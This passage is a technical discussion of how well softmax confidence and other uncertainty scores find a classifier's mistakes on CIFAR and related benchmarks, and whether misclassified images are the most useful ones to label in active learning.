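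The module did worse on harder datasets. Gashi, Deng and Elezi (2024), in *Deep Active Learning*, gave all methods the same network, settings and starting labels. On CIFAR-10, the module stayed about a point behind entropy in the last ten rounds. On CIFAR-100, it began to beat random selection only after the 14th of 20 rounds. On Caltech-256, which has larger photographs, it finished almost a point below random selection, while entropy finished more than four points above random selection.

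### When a second model can know more

In theory, predicting the loss with a separate model may add little, because a classification network's output already implies an estimate of its own loss. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) proved in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that, for two classes, a separate model can improve on this estimate only if the network is miscalibrated on some group of inputs that the separate model can pick out. If the separate model lowers the mean squared error of the loss estimate by α, the difference between the two estimates reveals a calibration failure of at least α/2. Conversely, a suitable calibration failure of size β allows an improvement of at least β².

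The network from earlier that gives 80% confidence to both an easy and a hard half of its images has such a failure. A second model that can tell the halves apart would find the mistakes more easily. But the same information could correct the network's own probabilities, and Gollakota and colleagues conclude that a module like Yoo and Kweon's should ideally add little at the end of training. The module may still be useful during training. A second model can also help if it has information that the first lacks, such as a patient's history when the first was given only the X-ray, or features from a much larger pretrained network.

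In practice, how much a separate error predictor can add to confidence depends on the dataset. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to train a small network to predict from the ResNet's features whether the ResNet's answer is wrong. They compared the squared error of this prediction with that of least confidence. On CIFAR-10, the small network's advantage hardly changed during training, and they conclude that confidence already captures most of the available signal. On CIFAR-100, the advantage grew considerably. Correcting the ResNet's general overconfidence didn't prevent this growth, but averaging five networks did.

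Rabanser and Papernot plot only the change in the advantage since the first epoch, not its absolute size, so the flat CIFAR-10 curve doesn't rule out a constant advantage. Squared error also doesn't measure how many mistakes a batch contains. From these results, a learned error detector seems more promising for a single network on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 or for an ensemble, but the results don't include its lift.

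### The cost of the extra labels

The small network in that experiment was trained on 10,000 labelled images that were not used to train the ResNet, which is more than active learning can usually set aside. With 5,000 labels, setting aside 20% would leave 4,000 for training. If the network were 80% accurate, it would misclassify about 200 of the other 1,000, and the small network would have only those mistakes to learn from. Yoo and Kweon train their module on the same images as the network, so they don't need to set any aside. But a network can memorise its training images, so they may reveal little about the mistakes it makes on new ones.

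Aljundi and colleagues had a similar problem when they replaced the holdout set with a random part of the training set. On imbalanced SVHN, accuracy fell by only 1 to 2 points. On imbalanced MNIST, it fell noticeably, because the training loss can drop to almost zero, which makes the direction of its gradient nearly random. If the loss on these training images is zero before and after every trial, all pool images get the same score and the selection is random.

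In their balanced experiments, Aljundi and colleagues used a holdout set as large as the starting set, which for CIFAR-10 means 5,000 extra labels. All the methods used these labels to decide when to stop training, but only theirs also used them to select images. They didn't test the obvious alternative of adding most of the holdout images to the training set and selecting by uncertainty, so it is unclear whether the holdout labels were more useful for finding mistakes than for training.

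The holdout set can be much smaller, at least for accuracy. On imbalanced SVHN, Aljundi and colleagues tried between 1 and 40 images per class and found that performance suffered only at the smallest sizes and differed little above two per class. But SVHN only has to cover ten digits, while confident mistakes on CIFAR-10 can come from unusual members of a class, such as ostriches among the birds. A holdout set with three images per class would have only three birds and would probably not include an ostrich.

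## Where uncertainty scores miss mistakes on CIFAR benchmarks

A network's confidence can be wrong in level, as when predictions made at 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, or in order, as when the network is more confident in a mistake than in many of its correct predictions. The ostrich that a network calls a deer with 97% confidence is an error in order. An algorithm that sends the least confident images to the annotator uses only the order, so wrong levels alone don't change which images it selects.

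### Wrong levels and wrong order

The usual measure of wrong levels is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 bins of equal width, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a network makes 800 predictions at 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 200 at 65% confidence, of which 45% are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

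Replacing every 95% confidence with 90% and every 65% with 45% reduces the ECE to zero, but the same 200 images still have the lowest confidence. Any correction that applies one increasing function to all the confidences keeps the images in the same order, so the batch contains the same images and the same mistakes, and AUROC doesn't change.

Temperature scaling, a common correction, is not quite of this kind. It divides every raw score by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, which makes an overconfident network less confident. The predicted label doesn't change, and the new confidence is

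p_max(T) = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−g_j / T))

where g_j is the top raw score's lead over class j, and the sum runs over all the other classes. With two classes there is only one lead, and the confidence grows with it at every temperature, so the order stays the same. With more classes, a higher temperature gives more weight to the distant rivals, and images with many of them lose the most confidence.

The images A, B and D, which least confidence, margin and entropy ranked differently, show the effect (the zeros stand for negligible probabilities):

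| Image | Probabilities | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02, 0, 0 | 50% | 46% |
| B | 0.45, 0.28, 0.27, 0, 0 | 45% | 39% |
| D | 0.52, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 52% | 34% |

The order from least to most confident changes from B, A, D to D, B, A. Kalita and Singh (2026) state in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that temperature scaling leaves the ranking by softmax confidence unchanged, but this is guaranteed only for two-class problems.

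Extremely high temperatures can make softmax confidence worse at finding mistakes. In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) tested CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs that can classify CIFAR images without having trained on them. With one version of CLIP, raising the temperature to 1,000 lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.889 to 0.845 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.812 to 0.769 on CIFAR-100, although the predictions and mistakes were the same. At such temperatures, the confidence ranking depends almost entirely on how far the top raw score exceeds the average score, and a close runner-up hardly matters.

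Mild temperature scaling probably changes the uncertainty ranking of few CIFAR-10 images. In Gogulapati's test, the rank correlation between confidence and entropy rounds to 1.000, which suggests that most images have at most one plausible class besides the predicted one.

### Overconfident networks can still rank well

A network can be overconfident and still tend to give its correct predictions higher confidence than its mistakes, because overconfidence concerns the level of the scores rather than their order. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger, 2017) drew attention to overconfidence in modern networks and used temperature scaling to correct it. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) showed that softmax confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions well above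 chance.

Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network is overconfident, but its confidence still ranks mistakes well, with an AUROC of 0.923. It made 76 mistakes on 1,000 images that it had not trained on, although its average confidence of 98.1% implies only 19. Its ECE on the test set was 0.049.

A score can become better calibrated while getting worse at ranking mistakes above correct predictions. A version of Gogulapati's combined score that uses only confidence and entropy estimates each prediction's probability of error with an ECE of 0.026 and has an AUROC of 0.924. Adding distance improves the ECE to 0.019 but lowers the AUROC to 0.881. With so few mistakes, the ECE gain could be due to chance. The AUROC loss has a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049, so it is too large to be explained by the choice of test images.

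Larger comparisons have found similar results. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that calibration methods often failed to improve error detection or made it worse. Also in 2023, Jaeger and colleagues found that softmax confidence was the best confidence score across a wide range of datasets and networks.

### Few scores beat softmax confidence on ordinary test images

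These are AUROCs for detecting mistakes on the ordinary CIFAR test images:

| Study | Data and network | Softmax confidence | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gogulapati | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.923 | Distance to the predicted class: 0.822 |
| Kalita and Singh | CIFAR-10, networks trained on it | 0.920 | Average over altered copies of the image: 0.939 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CLIP | 0.889 | Ranking of visual attributes: 0.890 |
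| Nguyen and colleagues | CIFAR-100, CLIP | 0.812 | Ranking of visual attributes: 0.834 |

In Gogulapati's test, misclassified images lay farther from the average for their predicted class than correctly classified images did (0.71 against 0.56 on a standardized scale), but confidence separated the two groups better. Gogulapati suggests, without testing it, that distance partly repeats the information in confidence and is otherwise mostly noise.

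Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found evidence of such repetition in networks trained on ImageNet. Distances to images of the predicted class detected mistakes with an AUROC 5.6 points higher than distances to the whole training set. When they combined the distances with softmax confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points.

Kalita and Singh scored each prediction by how consistent it stayed under small changes to the image. They slightly rotated, brightened, blurred and compressed each image, added noise and changed the contrast, then recorded how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. Over 201 evaluations, this score was worse than softmax confidence at detecting mistakes on clean images in every family of networks. In the family with frozen pretrained layers, the gap was 0.057 in AUROC, and the score needed 8 to 15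 times as much computation.

An alteration flips the label only if the top raw score's fall plus a rival's rise covers the top score's lead. If the lead is 6 and the alteration moves the list of raw scores by a distance of 4, the label can't flip, because two changes whose squares add up to at most 16 can add up to at most √2 × 4 ≈ 5.7. Whether a label flips therefore depends on the lead, which the network's ordinary output already contains, and on how far the scores move. The movement would help find mistakes only if it were larger for mistakes than for correct predictions with the same lead. Kalita and Singh measured this and got an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. Averaging the predictions over altered copies was the only variant to beat softmax confidence on networks trained on CIFAR-10.

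Nguyen and colleagues replaced class names with visual attributes that the language model GPT-3.5 listed for each class, such as "humps on back" for a camel, and compared each image with all of them. In the simplest version, if 7 of the 10 best-matching attributes belong to the predicted class, the confidence is 70%. On CIFAR-100, the attributes also change the predictions and raise accuracy from 58.4% to 66.5%, so the gain there is not purely a gain in ranking. With a second version of CLIP, the attributes did slightly worse than softmax confidence on both datasets.

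Dropout and ensembles don't clearly beat softmax confidence on ordinary images either. In the CIFAR-10 test by Rabanser and colleagues, Monte Carlo dropout found about as many mistakes as least confidence. Ensembles are harder to compare because they also change the predictions. On CIFAR-10, *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 99.32 for an ensemble of five networks and 99.18 for a specially designed single network. These scores look nearly perfect because the metric evidently treats correct predictions as the targets, so with accuracy of about 92.5%, even a random ranking would score about 92.5. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary network, so it doesn't show what either method gains over softmax confidence.

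The clearest exception is the late-disagreement score of Rabanser and colleagues, which uses information that the finished network no longer contains.

How well softmax confidence ranks mistakes also depends on how the network was trained. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 normally and another with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image onto another. CutMix raised accuracy slightly, from 77.3% to 77.8%, but worsened the ranking of mistakes as measured by the risk-coverage curve. A team that adopts a training technique for its accuracy could therefore get worse batches of images to label from the same score.

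### Confident mistakes

Even a good ranking misses some mistakes. If an annotator received the 2,000 test images on which Gogulapati's network was least confident, 98 of the network's 708 mistakes would remain among the other 8,000. Networks that rank less well miss far more. Nguyen and colleagues set a threshold on CLIP's softmax confidence that accepted 95% of its correct CIFAR-10 predictions, but the threshold also accepted 59% of its mistakes. The best version of their attribute score still accepted 51%.

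Shin and Kim attribute these misses to how much information confidence discards. A ResNet-18 represents each image by 512 numbers, and confidence compresses them into one. Almost any small change in the representation could leave that number the same, so two very different images can have equal confidence. This shows only that confidence could discard useful information, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

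Their detector, CANARY, tries to recover some of it. It works as follows.

1. Take the representations of the training images that the network classifies correctly, and remove the directions in which they vary most. These mainly separate the classes, and confidence already reflects them.
2. For a new image, remove the same directions and measure the distance from what remains to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class.
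3. Merge this distance with softmax confidence, using a weight tuned on held-out images.

For two networks trained on CIFAR-100, the gain on corrupted test images was small. Average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.796 for a ResNet-18 and from 0.787 to 0.788 for a WideResNet. On its own, the remaining part of the representation hardly distinguished these networks' mistakes from their correct predictions, with an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.57.

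Shin and Kim also acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an image that looks typical of the wrong class. If the network represents an ostrich the way it represents an ordinary deer, both its confidence and the ostrich's distance to the deer images will look normal.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

Confidence is much worse at ranking mistakes when images are corrupted. CIFAR-100-C consists of the CIFAR-100 test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Shin and Kim compared 20 detectors on it. On average, the best detector was fDBD, which scores an image by how close its representation is to the boundaries between classes.

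| Corruption | ResNet-18, softmax | ResNet-18, fDBD | WideResNet, softmax | WideResNet, fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.710 | 0.741 | 0.675 | 0.709 |
| Blur | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.781 | 0.790 |
| Weather | 0.832 | 0.833 | 0.841 | 0.846 |
| Digital | 0.818 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.830 |
| Average | 0.792 | 0.801 | 0.787 | 0.800 |

The type of damage matters more than the choice between these two detectors. Softmax confidence does 12 to 17 points worse on noise than on weather effects, and fDBD recovers only about 3 of those points.

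Some detectors did far worse than softmax confidence. Deep kNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training images regardless of class, had an average AUROC of 0.30 on the ResNet-18 and 0.26 on the WideResNet. It usually rated correct predictions as more suspicious than mistakes. Reversing its order would give 0.70 and 0.74, still below softmax confidence. Researchers developed this method to detect images that belong to none of the classes, not to find misclassified images from those classes.

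On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, Kalita and Singh's consistency score beat the margin between the top two raw scores, and its advantage grew with the network's overconfidence. The gain didn't carry over to kinds of damage that the researchers hadn't used to set up the detector, so a team would need to know in advance how its images are likely to be damaged.

Ensembles don't prevent accuracy from falling on corrupted images. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with Monte Carlo dropout fell from 93.6% on the CIFAR-10 test set to 57.8% at the strongest level of corruption, where a deep ensemble reached 57.5%. The paper reports that ensembles were the best calibrated, but calibration concerns confidence levels and doesn't show that ensembles ranked the mistakes better.

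A pool collected from the internet will also contain pictures that belong to none of the classes. Li, Sha and colleagues mixed such pictures into the CIFAR-100 test set and counted a failure whenever a detector accepted one. When the foreign pictures came from similar collections, such as CIFAR-10, no other single score was better than softmax confidence at accepting correct predictions while rejecting everything else. When they came from very different collections, such as handwritten digits, the best specialized detector scored 58.0 out of 100, against 57.0 for softmax confidence. The network's prediction is wrong on every such picture, but labeling a batch full of them wastes an annotator's time.

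### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Some confident mistakes on CIFAR are labeling errors in the dataset. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious test labels and had people check them. The checkers confirmed errors in 0.54% of the CIFAR-10 test labels and 5.85% of the CIFAR-100 test labels. These are minimum figures, because the checkers saw only the flagged labels.

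For CIFAR-10, that means 54 images. If Gogulapati's network confidently gave the sensible answer on all of them, they would make up 8% of its 708 recorded mistakes but more than half of the 98 mistakes outside the 2,000 least confident images. On CIFAR-100, a network with 77.3% accuracy makes about 2,270 mistakes, and up to 585 of them (26%) could be label errors. The share of confident mistakes that a better score could find is therefore smaller than the raw counts suggest, especially on CIFAR-100.

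Ambiguous images, by contrast, make mistakes easy to find with any uncertainty score. Strong noise probably makes many of the small CIFAR images ambiguous. This would explain part of the low AUROC on noisy images, since no score can predict which of two equally plausible labels the dataset records.

### Cats, dogs and other confusable classes

Mistakes on CIFAR-10 cluster in a few animal classes. Gogulapati's network classified 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs. This pair, one of 45 possible pairs of classes, accounted for 19% of all mistakes. The next most common confusions were cats classified as birds (28), birds as deer (26) and cats as deer (25).

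Confidence detects these mistakes if the network gives cat and dog similar probabilities. It misses them if the network has learned a misleading clue, such as a pose or background common among the labelled cats, and confidently classifies dogs as cats because of it. Gogulapati doesn't report the confidence of each confusion, so the results don't show how often either happens.

A network that is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another can also rank its predictions in the wrong order. For example, if its "cat" predictions at 90% confidence are right 75% of the time and its "automobile" predictions at 85% confidence are right 97% of the time, least confidence would select the automobiles first, although the cats are about eight times as likely to be wrong. A separate correction for each predicted class, unlike a single correction for all predictions, can repair this because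 it may lower the cats' confidence below that of the automobiles. Fitting these corrections requires enough held-out labelled images of every class.

### Networks trained on few labels

Active learning starts with the networks whose confidence is least reliable. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 from each class, and measured an ECE of 0.329 on the pool. They then added 100 labels in each of 100 rounds. These are the test results when least confidence chose the images:

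| Labels | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 54.9% | 0.345 |
| 6,000 | 60.8% | 0.313 |
| 8,500 | 64.7% | 0.285 |
| 11,000 | 66.1% | 0.278 |

If the calibration error is all overconfidence, the network with 3,500 labels is on average about 89% confident and right 55% of the time, and the network with 11,000 labels is about 94% confident and right 66% of the time. Part of the overconfidence may come from training without altered copies of the images, which are a standard way to limit memorising. Gogulapati's network, which was trained on 45,000 images with random crops and flips, had an ECE of 0.049.

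High ECE doesn't prove that the early networks rank their mistakes badly. Bui and colleagues argue that poor calibration harms uncertainty sampling. In their MNIST experiment, they multiplied each image's raw scores by a different random number, and the network that selected images by least confidence then learned less than one using their own method. But using a different multiplier for each image scrambles the order of the images by confidence as well as changing the confidence levels. The experiment therefore shows that a scrambled order hurts, but not whether wrong confidence levels alone do.

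### Calibrated uncertainty sampling

The method that Bui and colleagues propose asks the annotator first for the images on which the network seems worst calibrated. For each pool image, the program goes through these steps:

1. Compare the image's softmax probabilities with those of every labelled image, and give the labelled images with the most similar probabilities the greatest weight.
2. Compute the weighted share of each class among the true labels of these images. This estimates how often each class is correct when the network gives such probabilities.
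3. Add up the absolute differences between these shares and the network's own probabilities. The sum is the image's estimated calibration error.
4. Rank the pool by this error, largest first, and break ties by least confidence.

Suppose the network gives an image a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, and among labelled images with similar probabilities, 80% are cats and 20% are dogs. The estimated calibration error is |0.8 − 0.9| + |0.2 − 0.1| = 0.2.

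After 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs, the results were:

| Method | Test accuracy | Test ECE | Pool ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.8% | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| Least confidence | 66.1% | 0.278 | 0.224 |
| BALD | 65.9% | 0.272 | 0.218 |
| BADGE | 67.0% | 0.270 | 0.219 |
| Calibrated uncertainty sampling | 67.0% | 0.261 | 0.206 |

The method had the lowest calibration error (ECE) and tied with BADGE for accuracy. Its ECE was 0.017 lower than that of least confidence, but about 0.009 of this would follow from its 0.9-point higher accuracy alone if the network was overconfident and its confidence stayed the same. The improvement is also modest compared with the remaining error, as an ECE of 0.261 means that confidence differs from accuracy by 26 points on average. The pool and test columns aren't directly comparable. They differ by 0.053 even for random selection, which should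 leave a pool that resembles the test set.

Bui and colleagues measured accuracy and ECE but did not count how many of the selected images the network had misclassified. There is little reason to expect their method to find more mistakes than least confidence does, because calibration error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. For example, the network might give one image 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog" when the true shares are 60% and 40%, and give another image 60% and 40% when the true shares are 90% and 10%. Both have a calibration error of 0.6, but the first prediction has a 40% chance of being wrong and the second has a 10% chance. To find mistakes, one would rank the images by their estimated chance of error, using the shares from step 2.

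The estimate also relies on images that the network trained on. If the network has memorised them, it gives each one's correct label a probability of nearly 100%. The labelled images closest to a pool image then all belong to the class the network predicts for it, so step 2 gives that class a share of 100%. The calibration error becomes 2(1 − p_max), twice the least-confidence score, so the method ranks images exactly as least confidence does. The two rankings can differ only to the extent that the network has not memorised its labels.

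A theorem in the paper bounds the calibration error on the rest of the pool. The argument is that if the images that had the largest errors have small errors after retraining, the remaining images must too. But the ranking comes from the network before retraining, and retraining can change which images have the largest errors, so the bound doesn't follow without a further assumption.

Bui and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, a simpler remedy, on MNIST, setting aside 20% of the labels to choose the temperature. This left fewer images for training, so accuracy was clearly lower than with their method. Calibration was also worse.

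## Is a misclassified image the most useful one to label?

Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues treated a network's mistakes as a sign of informative images. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. A network learns nothing from a label that it already predicts.
2. It learns something from a label that contradicts its prediction.
3. A batch with more mistakes therefore improves the network more than a batch of the same size with fewer.

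The third premise also assumes that a network learns about the same amount from each misclassified image. If this assumption and all the premises held, the error oracle would be the best possible selector. The dispersion study doesn't report the accuracy of networks trained on the oracle's selections, so we need to check each premise separately.

### Labels that confirm a prediction

The first premise is exactly right for the perceptron, a linear classifier from the 1950s, which changes its weights only when it misclassifies a training example. Modern networks usually train on cross-entropy, which is −ln p for an image whose recorded class has probability p. During training, this loss raises the raw score of the recorded class with a strength of 1 − p. With two classes, the numbers are:

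| Probability of the recorded class | Prediction | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Correct | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.51 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 0.49 | Wrong | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | Wrong | 4.61 | 0.99 |

Training on an image the network classified correctly at 51% confidence changes its weights almost as much as training on one it misclassified at 51%, but only the misclassified image adds to the selection error rate. The premise that a misclassified image is the most useful one to label is nearly true at 99% confidence, where a wrong prediction changes the weights far more than a correct one. Similarly, Toneva and colleagues removed the 30% of CIFAR-10 images that their network forgot least, and accuracy hardly changed.

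Raj and Bach analysed a classifier in which the cut-off is sharp. It gives each example a score f, and its sign is the predicted class. With the true label written as y = 1 or y = −1, the size of the update depends on

max(0, 1 − y f)

A correct prediction with a score of 0.1 gives 0.9, and a wrong one with the same score gives 1.1. The model learns nothing from a label only if the prediction is correct and the score is at least 1 away from zero. Ideally one would skip exactly those labels, but identifying them requires knowing y. Raj and Bach therefore request a label with probability 1/(1 + μ|f|), where μ is a constant. This rule is as likely to skip a confident mistake as an equally confident correct prediction, and it requests many labels for correct predictions near the boundary. They still proved that, if a linear boundary separates the classes with a margin, the expected loss falls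 at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of examples seen, labelled or not.

### Mistakes that teach little or do harm

The brown blur that half of all people call a cat and half a dog tests the second premise. Suppose the network gives each class 50%. Whatever it predicts, the recorded label contradicts it half the time. A "dog" label then pushes the dog score up by 0.5, and a "cat" label on the next such blur pushes it back down. If q_k is the true probability of class k, the average push on its raw score is

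q_k − p_k

which is zero here. The network already gives the best possible answer, so its mistakes on blurs contain nothing to learn. A clear cat to which the network gives 55% is the opposite case. The prediction is never wrong, but the average push is 0.45.

Some images count as misclassified only because their labels are wrong, such as a horse that the dataset lists as a deer. If the network gives "horse" a probability of 99%, training on the "deer" label pushes it almost as hard as possible in the wrong direction. An error oracle would select such images. The 54 confirmed label errors in the CIFAR-10 test set are about 0.5% of its images but could be up to 8% of the mistakes of Gogulapati's network, so a batch drawn from those mistakes could have 14 times as many wrong labels as a random one. Practical scores are less likely to select these images because they don't use the labels and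 usually rank confident predictions low.

### Many mistakes with one cause

Suppose the pool contains 500 nearly identical photographs of ostriches, and the network calls every one a deer. A batch of all 500 has a selection error rate of 100%, but labeling a handful would probably correct the network's predictions for the rest, so the annotator would waste most of the work. Another batch of 500 with a 40% error rate contains 200 mistakes, but if they come from fifty different kinds of confusion, it could improve the network much more.

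With any score that rates images one at a time, the highest-scoring images need not form the best batch. For BALD, Paplhám and colleagues note that the information a batch gives about a model is at most the sum of its images' scores.

It is also hardly worth correcting a mistake on an outlier, such as a satellite photograph of a ship when every test picture shows ships from the shore.

### Expected error reduction

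All of these cases follow from the definition of a useful label. Roy and McCallum proposed in 2001 to choose the example whose label is expected to lower the retrained model's error the most. Let R(D) be the error rate, over the whole test distribution, of a network trained on the labelled set D. The expected error reduction of an image x is

EER(x) = R(D) − Σ_y q_y R(D with x labelled y)

where the sum runs over the labels that x might receive and q_y is the true probability of each one.

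For example, suppose the network certainly misclassifies one image, which belongs to a group of similar pictures that make up 0.1% of test images. A second image belongs to a group that makes up 5%, and there is a 40% chance that the network is wrong about that whole group. If a single label fixes a group, the gains are:

- first image: 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 percentage points
- second image: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2 percentage points

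The second label is worth twenty times as much, although it is less likely to reveal a mistake. The gain is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the share of test images that the label would correct, and the selection error rate measures only that chance. The gain per label also depends on how many labels a group needs. If the larger group needed 30, its gain per label would fall to 0.07 points, and labeling the certain mistake would be the better choice.

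Nobody can compute this score exactly for an image network. With 45,000 pool images and ten classes, choosing one image to label would take 450,000 training runs, and the true probabilities are unknown. Roy and McCallum let the pool stand in for the test distribution and replaced the true probabilities with the model's own, which brings back the problem of confident mistakes. If the network assigns a 97% probability to "deer" for an image of an ostrich, nearly all of the benefit of labeling the image comes from the label "bird", but the estimate gives that label a weight of at most 3%.

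### Risk and regret

Some mistakes are unavoidable, and one might hope to repair the check by ignoring them. Paplhám and colleagues call the expected loss of the current model on an image its true risk, and they split it into the loss that the best possible predictor would also suffer and the rest, the regret. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and the network predicts class m, then

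true risk = 1 − q_m

unavoidable part = 1 − max_k q_k

regret = max_k q_k − q_m

Suppose 60% of people call a picture a cat and 40% call it a dog. If the network predicts "dog", its risk is 60%, of which 40% is unavoidable and 20% is regret. For the blurry image on which people split evenly, the risk is 50% and the regret is zero.

Retraining can't change the unavoidable part of the error, so the expected error reduction equals the expected fall in regret over all test images. In one experiment, Paplhám and colleagues added randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images to the training set and measured the regret of cross-entropy against the human votes in CIFAR-10H. Average regret fell from 2.19 with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000.

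On CIFAR-10, ambiguity affects the ranking of images less than their blur suggests. For networks trained on 45,000 images, regret made up 69% of the true risk, and the two ranked the test images almost identically (rank correlation 0.99). Replacing risk with regret would therefore hardly change which images come first. It also would not answer the other objections, because regret, like a mistake, concerns one image and the current network. An outlier, for example, can have a large regret and an expected error reduction near zero.

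### Each task has its own ideal score

Paplhám and colleagues worked out the best possible score for each of the tasks that researchers use to judge uncertainty estimates:

| Task | Ideal score |
|---|---|
| Withhold the predictions with the largest expected loss | True risk |
| Withhold the predictions that fall furthest short of the best possible ones | Regret |
| Detect images from a foreign source | How much more common the image is in the foreign source than in the original one |
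| Choose the one label that lowers test error most | Expected error reduction |
| Choose the one label that reveals most about the model's parameters | BALD |

Counting mistakes suits the first task, deciding which predictions to withhold. The true risk finds the most mistakes and is the ideal score for that task, but not for active learning. Paplhám and colleagues also proved that when both the risk and the regret of the accepted predictions must be limited, the ideal score is a weighted sum of the unavoidable loss and the regret, with at least as much weight on the regret. Expected error reduction isn't such a sum, because it depends on how retraining changes the predictions for other images.

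To show how much the ideal scores can differ, they built a problem in which they could calculate each one exactly. The task is to predict a number y from a number x between 0.01 and 1. In one region, the true curve oscillates quickly and the noise is small. In a second, around 0.4, training data are scarce, and in a third, towards the right end, the noise is large. They fitted a model to 50 points and, for each score, selected the 20% of the range where that score was highest.

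Ranking by true risk selected points in the noisy region, while ranking by regret selected points where the model was wrong. The points selected by true risk and by expected error reduction had an overlap of at most 1%, measured as the share of points in either set that were in both. The overlap between risk and regret was 26%. Paplhám and colleagues designed the problem to separate the regions, so these figures don't measure how often the scores would select different photographs. But they show that a perfect detector of large losses can select almost none of the points whose labels are most useful.

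The results on CIFAR-10 are similar but less clear. Across fourteen uncertainty methods, the rankings by ability to find mistakes and by active-learning accuracy had a correlation of 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero with so few methods. DDU, which scores an image by how unusual its internal representation is, ranked fourth at finding mistakes and thirteenth at active learning. But most of these methods train their own kind of network, so the active-learning ranking partly measures how good a classifier each one produces.

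### Selecting labels by the true risk and the true regret

Paplhám and colleagues also ran the experiment directly on DCIC, a suite of image collections with several human labels for every image, covering subjects such as plankton, tree species and microscopy. In each run they started with 500 labelled images, added 500 in each of eight rounds (half as many on the smallest collection, Benthic), and retrained a ResNet-18 that had been pretrained on ImageNet. In one version, the network learned from the full distribution of human answers for each selected image, and in the other it learned only the most common answer, as in ordinary labelling.

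Selecting by the true risk is the closest they came to an error oracle. With one label per image, it did worse than random selection in all three runs on six of the seven collections. These are the test accuracies, averaged over the eight rounds:

| Collection | Random | True risk | True regret | Best standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benthic | 65.3% | 58.9% | 60.5% | not tested |
| MiceBone | 77.1% | 77.1% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
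| Pig | 51.0% | 44.9% | 47.7% | 51.3% |
| Plankton | 87.2% | 85.1% | 85.6% | 88.7% |
| Treeversity#1 | 77.2% | 73.4% | 74.1% | not tested |
| Treeversity#6 | 76.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | not tested |
| Turkey | 81.7% | 79.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The last column shows the best of several ordinary scores from the same network, such as entropy, margin and dropout estimates. Picking the best score after seeing the results gives it an advantage, but the pattern doesn't depend on that. In 79 of 81 comparisons across both versions of the experiment, an ordinary score led to better labels than the true regret, which measures exactly how far the network was from the best possible answer.

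Selecting by true regret changed accuracy by a median of −4.0% relative to random selection with single labels, and by −0.2% with the full distributions. These medians exclude two of the seven collections, on which the regret rankings of the methods were unstable. Including them gives −3.9% and 0.0%. With the full distributions, selecting by true risk was clearly worse than random selection only on Benthic and Pig. On the rest, it was within about half a point of random selection.

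The match with an error oracle is imperfect because Paplhám and colleagues measured risk and regret with cross-entropy, which can rank a correct prediction above a mistake. Suppose 60% of people call an image a cat and 40% call it a dog, while the network puts 99% on "cat" and 1% on "dog". The risk is −0.6 ln 0.99 − 0.4 ln 0.01 = 1.85. For a clear cat that the network misclassifies, putting only 20% on "cat", the risk is −ln 0.20 = 1.61. The ambiguous image is therefore labelled first, and the annotator's single label, "cat", confirms what the network already predicts. This may be why single labels gave worse results than full distributions, which would have taught the network that the image is 60% cat. An error oracle would skip this image. It would also pick mistakes regardless of confidence, while cross-entropy ranks the most confident mistakes highest, and these are more likely to be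 oddities.

The result was the reverse on photographs of faces, where the task is to predict the age people guess for the person shown. Each run started with 100 faces, added 100 in each of ten rounds, and retrained only a small network on top of a fixed one. Selecting by the true regret lowered the average error by a median of 2.8% with the full distributions of human guesses and 7.5% with single labels.

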